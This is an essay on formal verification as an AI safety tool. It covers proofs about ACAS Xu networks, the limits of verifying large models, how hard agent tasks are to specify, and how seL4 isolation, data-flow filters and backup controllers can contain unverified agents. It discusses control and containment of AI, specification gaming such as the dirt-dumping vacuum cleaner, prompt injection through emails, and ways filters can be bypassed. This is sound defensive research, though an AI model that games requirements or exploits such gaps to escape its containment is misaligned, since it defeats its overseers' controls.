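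In one case, a fast intruder caught up with a slow aircraft even though the aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came into range. A longer range might have prevented this. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned it back in. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

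Bak and Tran obtained a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises) after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers only the system with rounding. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision using the original networks.

The collisions are consistent with the Reluplex theorems, since a network can give sensible advice in every situation that Katz and colleagues described and still steer an aircraft into another one later. They don't show that today's ACAS Xu is unsafe, because the networks were an early prototype. Bak and Tran also didn't examine the original table, so the fault may not have come from the networks' imitation of it.

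The search was far better than simulation at finding rare failures. Random flights produced, on average, about 17 collisions per 1.5 million flights when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when they started at different altitudes.

The rounding step makes the network behave like a large table, so the method works for a network of any size, as long as it has few inputs. ACAS Xu's networks have five, and each extra input multiplies the size of the table.

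### Proofs from understanding a network

Another approach is to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement (*mechanistic interpretability*) and use that explanation in the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had about 8,300 weights.

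There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so takes about 140 trillion operations and shows that the transformers are right 99.92 percent of the time on average. A network with that accuracy still gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, so the best available theorem is about its success rate.

The team examined the weights and found that the transformers copy one of the four numbers to the output, and that the share each number gets, its *attention*, grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number increases by 1. This led to a much shorter proof, which shows that if a transformer is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated ones. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 34 million operations, 4 million times fewer than trying everything, and guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy.

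A proof that used the whole explanation needed only 2 million operations but guaranteed 70 percent. The explanation is slightly wrong, because the weights also contain small irregularities with no pattern anyone could find. A proof must assume that these combine in the worst possible way, which in one part of the network made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would no longer be formal verification.

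Researchers have since extended the method to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and similar operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the key bottleneck for larger models is that people write these proofs by hand. AI agents like those that wrote the xv6 proof might help, but they cannot shorten a proof if the network has no simple structure to exploit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a more modest goal in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They certify that a finding about one input, such as which parts of it a transformer attends to most, also holds for small changes to that input.

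### How large and how strong

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest among thirteen tools. The contest still includes the ACAS Xu questions. Some of these originally took days to answer, but tools now get 116 seconds for each. The table shows the range of networks in the contest and one from outside it. The parameter counts of the smaller networks are rounded.

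| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| controllers for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | from any safe state within set limits, the machine stays safe |
| sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | rewordings of a sentence get the same classification |
| one ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | particular advice in a range of situations |
| planner for Airbus Beluga cargo (not in the contest) | 105.8 million | plans still meet the constraints if the data change by up to 5 percent |
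| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | slight changes to one image do not change its label |

The strongest property proved about neural networks is an invariant like those of seL4, and it holds for some of the smallest networks. It covers both the network and the machine that the network controls. These machines have between two and six state variables.

For large networks, the property verified is usually *local robustness*: if a network labels one image correctly, it gives the same label to every image that differs from it by no more than a set amount per pixel. Each proof covers only one image and those close to it. Verification also succeeds only some of the time. *Veriphi* (2026) reports that a tool verified the Beluga planner on four of ten sampled problems.

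Transformers are even harder to verify. The contest includes two that classify images, which their designers deliberately limited to two and three layers. The networks label about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The tools have to prove that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range, about one step of brightness.

Of the verified networks, the sentence filters come closest to handling language. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The proof covers a box of such lists, including those for a set of automatically generated rewordings of the question. It does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

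A language model with 13 billion parameters has 94 times as many as VGG-16 and a million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The largest models with published weights have about a trillion. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 13 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes, but the largest graphics processor (GPU) in the contest has 24 gigabytes of memory. Verification also needs memory for the lines that bound each neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread the work over two GPUs. One method halved the peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Another left the bounds unchanged but saved only 34 to 39 percent.

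More memory would not solve the problem of covering every possible input. A tool can describe all small changes to an image with one range of values per pixel. A prompt, however, is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any tool that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. A proof could instead cover only prompts that follow a strict pattern, such as a form with one blank, but users do not write that way. The proof would also need a precise statement of what the model should do, and whether anyone can supply one is a separate question.

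The tools are part of the trusted base. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its test problems exist only to catch faulty tools. Many tools model the network with exact numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, so a result very close to the limit can change. The subtracting program failed because of a similar mismatch. Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that tools could output proofs for a separate program to check. If that checker were verified, the tools could be removed from the trusted base.

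### Weights that change

A proof about a network holds for one set of weights. After a small change to seL4, its team could keep most of the proof and repair the rest. A training step usually changes nearly every weight a little, and the proof has no lemmas about separate parts that could be reused. Developers who retrained an ACAS Xu network would have to prove all its properties again, though for a small network they can do this by rerunning the automatic tools. A public commitment to the weights, like the one in *Sable*, would let users confirm that a company is running the verified version.

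A network's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. A language model's output depends on its whole input, which for an agent may include notes from earlier sessions, web pages and tool results. A theorem about every possible input would cover all of these, just as seL4's theorem covers whatever user programs do. But a theorem about small changes to a few chosen inputs is unlikely to cover a note that the agent wrote last week. An agent with tools can also write and run a script that did not exist when the network was verified.

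An agent might also retrain itself or build its own successor. If it tried to prove that successor reliable, it would face the Gödel problem. In 2015, Russell and colleagues did not know whether other methods of similar strength would face it too. The proof about the Lean checker con-leche avoided the problem only because people accepted an assumption from outside the system.

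## Can an AI agent's task and surroundings be specified for proof?

Even with a tool that could prove any true theorem about a neural network of any size, someone would still have to write the theorem. For an agent, it would take the form "if φ, then ψ" from the 2015 article, where φ describes the surroundings and ψ the behaviour people require. Some requirements are easy to write, such as a spending limit, but nobody has found a way to write "do what the user meant". The description φ would also have to cover airlines, websites and other people.

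### Filling in the blanks

Suppose a travel-booking agent receives the request "Get me to Lisbon for Thursday's conference, for under €400." The agent is a language model that can search airline sites, read the user's calendar and email, and pay with the user's card. The table compares the theorem for this agent with seL4's integrity theorem, which also concerns programs that act with limited authority.

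| Blank | seL4's integrity theorem | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| the system | 7,500 lines of C | a model's weights, its instructions and everything it reads |
| state of the world | memory, registers and capabilities | bookings, bank balances, and the plans and wishes of several people |
| possible steps | a short list of kernel calls, and changes to memory the program can access | any request to any website, any email to anyone |
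| φ | the processor follows its model; the starting capabilities are as listed | timetables are right, sellers are honest, the calendar is up to date |
| ψ | a program changes only what it has authority to change | the right trip at an acceptable price, with no harm to anyone |

seL4's theorem refers only to things inside the machine, such as the kernel's record of who holds which capability. If an AI agent is asked to book "the right trip", the specification would have to refer to the user's wish, which no computer stores. There is also no list of what a hotel clerk might do after the agent emails them.

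seL4's guarantee also holds whatever user programs do, but the travel agent's depends on the good behaviour of others. If websites may do anything, one of them can take the money and issue no ticket, so no agent that ever pays can be certain of getting its user to Lisbon.

An agent that changes a company's code is an easier case, because its surroundings are mostly files. If somebody has written a formal specification for a function, the agent can write the function and a proof that it meets the specification. Most company code has no specification, though, and a typical request is closer to "make the invoice page faster without breaking anything". "Anything" includes programs customers wrote that rely on quirks of the old page.

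### Requirements that can be stated

The spending cap looks like the simplest requirement. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of the bookings so far, then at every moment of every run:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ 400

The rule that an agent's bookings never total more than €400 is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. It holds at the start, when the total is zero, and every step preserves it if the system refuses any booking that would take the total over €400. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a cost, because a hotel room that is free to reserve may carry a €150 penalty for not turning up. The safe choice is to count the most that each booking could cost, in euros at a stated exchange rate.

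For the coding agent, a natural requirement is that it never writes outside the project's folder. A link inside the folder can lead to a file somewhere else, so the specification has to refer to the file that a name finally reaches. seL4 avoids this problem because a capability identifies the object itself. Even with a better definition, an agent that meets the requirement can still cause damage outside the folder. For example, it could edit a script in the folder that a company server runs every night with wider permissions, causing the server to delete the customer database. seL4's integrity theorem has the same limit where programs share memory.

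People can write many more requirements of this kind, such as that no email goes outside the company or that no more than a megabyte of data leaves per day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that securing only what people can formally define still substantially reduces the ways agents could exploit a system. It calls for proofs here because agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor, and may attack the systems they run on.

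These requirements only limit what the agent does, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The 2015 article mentioned a way to require a little more. In a *partial program*, as Russell and colleagues described it, the designer imposes structure on the behaviour and leaves the rest to learning. The fixed part of a travel-booking agent might make it search, propose a trip, wait for approval, then pay exactly the approved amount to the approved seller. The network chooses the flight but cannot change the order of the steps, so a proof about the fixed part holds whatever the network chooses.

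### A requirement that is met and still wrong

Russell and colleagues illustrated a bad ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner that repeatedly dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. To put numbers on this, suppose ψ is "collects at least 100 grams of dirt an hour" and the floor has 10 grams on it. An ordinary cleaner collects the 10 grams and violates ψ. A cleaner that empties its container onto the floor nine times, collecting the dirt again each time, collects 100 grams and satisfies ψ. A proof assistant would accept a proof that the dumping cleaner satisfies ψ, but nobody could prove the same of the ordinary one. An AI system searching for a cleaner with such a proof would have to find one that dumps its dirt.

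The article's fix, requiring a clean floor, is better, but a cleaner could also meet that requirement by locking the children out of the room. A further clause could forbid locking doors, but then somebody would have to think of another way to meet the requirement without doing the job properly. The specification for the program that returns the larger of two numbers also needed an extra clause, but a short argument then showed that only one answer remained, and no such argument is available for a clean house.

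A complete specification isn't available for booking a trip. "Arrives in Lisbon before nine on Thursday and costs under €400" allows an eleven-hour overnight wait in an airport, or an arrival on the previous Sunday. Requiring the user's approval before the agent pays wouldn't solve the problem. Pressing the approve button is a precise event, but the user approves what the agent displays, and may approve a summary that leaves out the overnight wait.

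Limiting an AI system to giving advice runs into the same difficulty. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk posted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker pointed out that somebody will soon ask the tool for the best action as a series of robot commands. If that request is repeated in a loop, the tool becomes an agent, even though a theorem that it only produces text would still be true.

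"Do no harm" is hard to specify because it covers every consequence anywhere. To prove that an agent's requests never damage another company's computer, the specification would have to include that computer's faults, since a series of ordinary requests might trigger a bug in an old database. Software at least has definite behaviour that somebody could in principle write down.

### Proof as the only route

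Max Tegmark, who had co-written the 2015 article, later went much further. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever human experts can, only if they build it to provably meet human-written requirements. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also easy (their example is a 300-line Python checker for the proof system MetaMath), so people could accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

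The plan is to discover the necessary knowledge, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that it does. AI would do everything except the specification, which people would write with AI's help. Hardware would run a powerful program only if it came with a proof. For example, if a terrorist wanted to spread a virus, the AI system that designs molecules, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

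In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called writing the code and proving it the two really hard steps, and expected AI to make them routine. That forecast has held up well, as Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show. The evidence also supports keeping people in charge of the specification. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports case studies in which agents formalised numerical software in Lean. The agents were effective at local proofs but unreliable at designing what the proofs were about. Overall correctness improved most when experts set the representations, the assumptions and the relation between the levels in advance. Without this, agents could silently change the numerical meaning of the problem or weaken the theorem.

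Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that the powerful systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what the networks had learned and turn it into ordinary code. This would avoid the difficulties of verifying weights, but it depends on explaining how networks work, which researchers have done only partly, even for networks as tiny as those that Gross and colleagues studied.

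Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the *only* route because they predict that malicious AGIs will very likely find the weak points of any system without a proof of safety. For software, this prediction has become more convincing since 2023, and Anthropic now writes that AI can easily find and exploit the bugs in most programs. But a proof removes only the weak points that its model covers. The Rowhammer attack, for example, targets memory chips, so it can work even when the software has been proven correct. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal methods, describes a defence that includes them as still "swiss cheese even if an individual module is in some sense cheddar". Tegmark and Omohundro are right that only a proof gives mathematical certainty, but the impossibility of proving falsehoods does not settle whether other methods could make the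 risk acceptably small. The speaker at FAR.AI also wanted verification to be one of several safety methods, and warned against overstating what it can solve.

The plan's requirements also differ greatly in how hard they are to state. Tegmark and Omohundro write that anyone who wants an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them. "Never escapes" can be written as a rule about which messages may leave which machines. "Never lies" would need a formal account of what the system believes, and "never invents bioweapons" would need a definition of bioweapons that covers those not yet invented. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" are complex, and propose starting with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.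 That is a good place to start, although the requirement would still let in a thief who has stolen the owner's password.

### How much of the physical world needs a model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He gave the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40. Companies have spent far more on self-driving cars, which also come without any proof that they will not crash.

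His main example is DNA. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argued, someone would have to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require a detailed starting state. When Google's researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would take 1.4 million petabytes.

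A commenter on Dickson's post objected that it attacks a straw man, because the actual proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is partly right, since comparing an order with a list of forbidden sequences requires no biology, and engineers could prove that the comparison software is correct. But a list cannot cover a virus that nobody has catalogued. Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that the design system would refuse to make anything not "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's argument still holds against that requirement.

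Dickson may ask for too much precision. Engineers often need only a bound on one side. A car travelling at speed v, whose brakes slow it by at least a, stops within v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with brakes that manage at least 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. Better brakes only shorten the distance, so nobody has to simulate the tyres. The ACAS X theorem likewise assumes that the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more. Ice on the road makes the car's φ false, but an engineer can state that condition and look out for it. Designers can also build a system to fit the model, which is easier than modelling an existing one.

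This reply works where there is a quantity to bound. Dickson's other example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation, and no number like the braking distance limits how readers will interpret its messages. The chatbot's developers cannot know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

He also doubted that AI would help in time. He wrote that AI might get better at proving theorems, but that modelling is harder, and that an AGI would only be another expert-level worker on problems experts have already spent millions of hours on. This comparison underestimates how fast AIs can work and how many can work at once, as the xv6 proof shows. His distinction between proving and modelling has held up better. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) observes that a formal proof can establish what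 follows from a model, but that judging whether the model is relevant takes knowledge of the domain.

Dickson's last argument was that users could not tell whether a proof described the system in front of them. He thought this was impossible for a chatbot running remotely. Cryptography has since weakened that objection, because the method in *Sable* lets a company show that an answer came from particular weights. For a physical machine such as a synthesiser, which might contain a hidden fault or a back door, he still has a good case that somebody must inspect it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions and a match with the deployed system, but treats these as the conditions that give the evidence meaning. On that view, a car maker who publishes "safe unless the road is icy" has told buyers something useful.

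### Requirements for the whole system

Dickson cites Sanjit Seshia and colleagues on the uncertainty between a car's model and the road, but these computer scientists are more hopeful about finding ways around it. Their example is a car that brakes automatically when a camera and a neural network detect something ahead. Nobody can define "pedestrian" formally in terms of pixels, so there is no specification for the network. They instead specify the whole car, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. An engineer can then work out what the network has to detect. If the car needs 40 metres to stop and must keep 10 metres clear, the network has to detect anything in the lane while it is still at least 50 metres away. It doesn't have to distinguish a child from a fallen branch. Klein made the same observation to MIRI in 2014, adding that such a car only needs to drive much more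 safely than people do, which is far simpler than driving perfectly.

Other drivers are a harder problem. If the model lets them do anything, an accident is always possible and no proof can succeed. If it restricts them, a real driver may do something the model rules out. Seshia and colleagues suggest using probabilities where people can estimate them and allowing any behaviour where they can't. They also suggest that a tool calculate the weakest assumption about the surroundings under which the car is safe, and that the car check while driving that the assumption still holds. Researchers have done this in simple cases.

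Specifying the whole system helps with the car and with the travel agent's payments because anyone can measure a distance or an amount of money. But for the trip itself, the requirement on the whole system is what the user meant, so there is no higher-level requirement to work backwards from. They also suggest inferring specifications from examples, such as trips the user has approved. A tool could check the resulting formal statement, but the statement would be a learned guess, which may be wrong about the first trip that differs from the examples.

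### Behaviour nobody expected

*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that a proof can block bad behaviour by an AI system whose plans nobody can foresee, provided that people manage to write down what they want to rule out. The seL4 kernel is a precedent, because its team had no idea what people would run on it and needed to know only what counts as a violation. Klein, whose own kernel this is, has remarked that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour. His remark seems to rule out proofs about very capable agents altogether, but seL4 is a counterexample.

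A spending cap therefore holds against an agent much cleverer than its owner, as long as every payment goes through the check. Klein's remark applies to requirements that allow or forbid an action depending on its purpose or consequences. Sending a file to a colleague may be helpful or part of a fraud, and because the event looks the same in both cases, someone has to understand the plan to tell them apart.

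Klein himself pointed out a weakness in his partial exception for systems whose builders can show that their reasoning is sound. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots follow their laws to valid conclusions that surprise everyone. Sound reasoning from a bad requirement can lead to bad behavior, as with the dumping vacuum cleaner. For the remaining cases, Klein suggested treating such systems more the way people treat each other. Companies, for example, give employees cards with spending limits rather than proving theorems about them.

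### Guarantees relative to information or chance

The 2015 article proposed proving that a system acts correctly given the information it has. For the travel agent, ψ might become "buys only a ticket for which the airline's reply lists an arrival before nine on Thursday". The theorem then holds even if the plane is late. Dickson accepts such guarantees. He expects cars to produce proofs about their approximate model of the road while driving, and he expects those proofs to save lives.

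But the agent can satisfy ψ and still fail its user. If a fraudulent site lists a flight that doesn't exist, the agent buys it and the theorem still holds. "What the agent knows" is also harder to define for a language model than for a textbook agent, which has a separate module for estimating the state of the world. A language model has the text it has received, and an email in that text may contain a sentence written to look like the user's instruction. No formal test distinguishes instructions from other sentences. But ordinary software can record where each piece of text came from, so people can state a requirement such as "the agent pays only sellers on a list that the user typed."

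Probabilities offer a different kind of weaker guarantee. Klein gave MIRI the example of Firewire, a standard for connecting devices, whose protocol makes some decisions by a virtual coin toss and still allows definite claims about its behaviour. A language model also chooses its words at random, from probabilities that it calculates, so that part of the uncertainty is known. The requests it will receive are another matter. If an agent handles n randomly drawn tasks without a violation, then with confidence 1 − δ its rate of violations on such tasks is below

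ln(1/δ) / n

For 3,000 tasks and 95 percent confidence, the limit on the violation rate is about 0.1 percent, so an agent that made a million bookings could still commit 1,000 violations. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from the programming-languages conference PLDI, announces frameworks that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with guarantees that generalise better than those from benchmarks or from people trying to provoke failures.

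The formula, like the learning theorems in the 2015 article, assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the tested ones. But an attacker who finds the one request in a thousand that makes the agent misbehave will send it every time, so the measured failure rate of 0.1 percent gives no protection against that attacker.

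## Can verified software contain an AI that is not verified?

The 2015 article's more modest proposal was to build AI systems on verified software and prove nothing about the AI itself. This is appealing because a barrier around an agent works the same way however the agent behaves, even when an attacker has found a request that makes it misbehave. Russell and colleagues also suggested research on "containers" for AI systems that might do harm in less controlled surroundings. If a general container turned out to be too difficult, they thought people might design an AI system and its container together.

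A 2014 post in the forum thread *seL4, secure operating system kernel is being open-sourced*, written just before seL4 became open source, had already described the kernel as a possible foundation for "a boxed AI software stack".

Engineers can build such a barrier by isolating the agent, by filtering its requests, or by keeping a simpler controller ready to take over.

### Isolating the agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a computer that also holds its payroll. On seL4, isolation would work like this:

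1. An engineer puts the agent, the code store, the payroll software and the network software into separate programs.
2. The engineer lists which programs may communicate. In LionsOS, this list is a system description file. As *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) explains, a tool turns it into the kernel calls that set up the programs, the channels and the shared memory.
3. When the machine starts, each program receives capabilities to its own memory and channels and to nothing else.
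4. The agent runs. It can execute any code, including code it has just written, but it cannot read or change the payroll data because it has no capability to that memory.

The guarantee in step 4 is seL4's isolation theorem, with its usual limits, and nobody has to know what the weights do.

An agent can still cause harm through the channels it is permitted to use. *AgenticOS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read an internal data service, summarise text with a model and write a report. Every step is legitimate, but the report can disclose confidential information to people who should not have it.

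### Millions of lines outside the proof

Heiser puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines, about a thousand times the size of seL4 or more. He cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would give a system of 20 million lines between 20,000 and 60,000 bugs. Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. A language model usually runs on such a system, along with libraries for matrix arithmetic, a program that handles requests, and a driver for the GPU. The Linux driver for one Ethernet controller has 4,775 lines, and a GPU is a much more complicated device. (A second-year student wrote a LionsOS driver for the same controller in 569 lines.)

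LionsOS can reuse a Linux driver by running it inside a virtual machine, and its reference design for a shop till handles graphics this way. An engineer might do the same with the driver for a GPU that runs a language model. But a GPU reads and writes memory directly, so the machine also needs an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. The seL4 proofs assume that no device writes to memory harmfully. According to the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), Heiser's group was still working on a clean model for IOMMU support.

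It is simpler to leave the model on another computer and connect it to the agent's machine by a single channel. The GPU driver and everything around it are then untrusted code on that other computer, and the isolation theorem doesn't depend on them.

### The theorem behind Klein's filter

Klein's log file shows how a filter adds to isolation. He wanted three properties: the logging component touches only its own log, it writes but never reads, and no other component can write to the log. His filter, which stands between the other components and the file system, takes care of the last one. Written out in full, the theorem needs four assumptions:

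- **Kernel:** programs affect one another only through the channels in the configuration.
- **Configuration:** only the filter and the logger have a channel to the file system, and only the file system has one to the disk.
- **Filter:** it never forwards a request that could change the log.
- **File system:** it changes the log only when it receives a request that could change the log.

Only the logger can change the log. If the log changes, the file system must have received a request that could change it. Only the filter and the logger have channels to the file system, and the filter never forwards such a request, so the logger must have sent it.

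The argument doesn't depend on the other components, so one of them can be a language model under an attacker's control. The assumption about the file system is easy to overlook, though. If the filter checks only the names in write requests, it will forward a request to rename "notes" to "log", which replaces the log without writing to it. A safer filter forwards only the few request types that the engineer has examined.

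Combining the assumptions is harder in a proof assistant than on paper. The filter's proof would need a formal description of seL4's calls that suits programs outside the kernel. Sison calls the gap between the kernel's proofs and such programs "long-unbridged".

### Filters for AI agents

Several teams built filters of this kind for AI agents in 2026, and proved parts of them in Lean. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) opens with the example of a user who lets an agent read the company's inventory and upload status reports to an outside website, but doesn't want the inventory to leave the company. If the agent copies the inventory into the report and uploads it, the upload command is identical to an earlier, harmless one, so a filter that checks only the command cannot tell them apart.

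Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its calls to the operating system to work out where data may have gone. The inventory is labeled "sensitive", and copying it gives the report the same label, so Tether blocks the upload and discards the command's effects. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if none did. Because the policy is a Lean program, an engineer can also prove facts about it, for example that an agent never gets network access after reading a sensitive file.

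On two sets of realistic coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3 and 5.0 percent of the harmless runs. The results exclude actions that Tether cannot trace in detail, such as database queries, although it can detect and block them. They also exclude harmful actions that break no rule about the flow of data. Sistla and colleagues think no formal rule could stop such actions without making the agent much less useful.

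*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that carries out an agent's requests. Each tool needs a token for whatever it accesses. A network token, for example, lists the websites it covers. An agent can write new tools, but these can use only the tokens the agent already has. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the model, and they prove, among other things, that an agent never starts with more authority than the agent that created it. Their theorems cover individual checks and, as they acknowledge, none covers a whole session. They argue informally that the checks together protect the whole system.

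Both projects rely on the operating system underneath. L3M relies on the Linux kernel, the Lean compiler, six small C files and several ordinary programs such as Git. These filters are proved programs running on an unproved foundation, the reverse of the 2015 proposal to put an unproved AI system on a proved one. An attacker with a Linux exploit could bypass the filters, and every theorem would still be true.

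A filter also enforces only the rule that somebody wrote. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must supply a proof with each action, and a checker accepts or rejects it. According to the paper, a correctly enforced policy can still block safe actions or leave gaps. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a cryptographic certificate to an action, such as a flight booking, to show that it complies with a policy, but he notes that the certificate does not show that the policy is the right one. *Agenra* (2026) describes a Lean program that checks whether a person has approved an action and prevents anyone from using the approval twice, but the program does not check whether the person was right to approve it.

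### A backup controller

Klein described to MIRI a *simplex architecture* for vehicles, in which a complex controller operates the vehicle while a simple one with strong guarantees stays in the background. If a fault, attack or defect is about to take the vehicle outside its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and, for instance, flies an aircraft home or lands it in a free spot. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds a separate monitor that decides when to switch, using a rule that engineers must design for each system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets the monitor return control to the complex controller once the vehicle is safe and stable.

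The switching rule is where the proof comes in. Consider a car with speed v at distance d from a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by at least a, and the complex controller can speed it up by at most b. The monitor checks every T seconds. It lets the complex controller continue only if the car could still stop after the worst T seconds that controller could produce:

d ≥ vT + bT²/2 + (v + bT)²/(2a)

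The first two terms add up to the farthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the highest speed it can reach by then. At 20 metres per second, with a = 5, b = 2 and ten checks a second, the limit is about 42.8 metres. With one check a second it is 69.4 metres, so a monitor that checks less often has to intervene much earlier.

The invariant is that the car always has room to stop. The rule preserves it while the complex controller drives, and braking preserves it afterwards. Whatever the complex controller does, the car doesn't hit the obstacle, provided the sensors report the distance correctly and the brakes work as assumed. The complex controller can be a neural network of any size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, and notes that the safe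 controller doesn't need to do everything the complex one can.

The backup controller also needs protection from the software it replaces. A safety manual for Kry10 OS, a commercial system built on seL4, applies this principle to a machine that must stop when a person comes too near. Isolation helps keep faults in the ordinary software from corrupting the part that stops the machine.

Klein said that this design "doesn't work for everything". It needs a safe state and a simple way to reach it. A car can usually stop, though stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. For an agent that works with files and messages, the nearest equivalent is undoing its actions. L3M saves the old contents of a file before an agent edits it, and Eisenach and colleagues proved that it can restore them, assuming that Git returns what it stored. L3M cannot take back a message that has left the machine, so by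 default it requires review of any action that it can neither undo nor limit in advance with a token.

### Harms that pass through

The table applies the three designs to some possible harms.

| Harm | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| An agent changes another program's memory | isolation, if the two share no memory |
| An agent uploads confidential files to an unapproved site | a filter that every upload must pass through |
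| A car hits a stationary obstacle | a backup controller, if sensors and brakes work |
| A coding agent puts a subtle mistake in a file it may edit | none of them |
| A travel agent buys a terrible flight within its budget | none of them |
| A user follows an agent's bad medical advice | none of them |

A filter could refuse some terrible flights if someone thought to write the rule, but filtering advice is even harder. Eisenach and colleagues point out that none of their tokens controls what a model writes to a person or what that person then pastes elsewhere. Blocking this channel would make the system safe but useless.

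Engineers can restrict what an unverified AI is able to send to the rest of a system. The ACAS Xu networks choose among five advisories, so a monitor could check each choice against proven formulas for avoiding collisions, like those for ACAS X, before the aircraft acts on it. Nobody can do this for a chatbot that may write any paragraph, because its possible outputs don't fit on a short list and there is no formula to check them against.

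### Verified foundations in use

Very little published work runs AI agents on seL4. The seL4 Summit's 2026 programme covers AI agents that help engineers build seL4 systems, but has no talk about running agents on the kernel. The closest is Carrels, a prototype from Heiser's university that lets isolated programs start, stop and move while the system runs. Agents would need this because they often launch new programs, whereas a LionsOS system normally has a fixed set. *AgenticOS* proposes a small trusted kernel for agents that follows seL4's example.

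Amazon has the largest verified foundation on which customers can already run agents. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announced in June 2026 that every cloud server with the company's Graviton5 processor uses a verified component to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of Isabelle models and proofs. The proofs establish functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the core operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly, and they do not yet cover managing PCI devices, which include most GPUs. Amazon's engineers wrote these accounts, and the company plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

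Futurum Group's *AWS Graviton5 Reframes the CPU as Agentic AI Infrastructure* reports that Amazon is marketing this isolation for systems of many AI agents. The theorem covers only the isolation of one customer's virtual machine from another's, so an agent can still delete a database in its own virtual machine.

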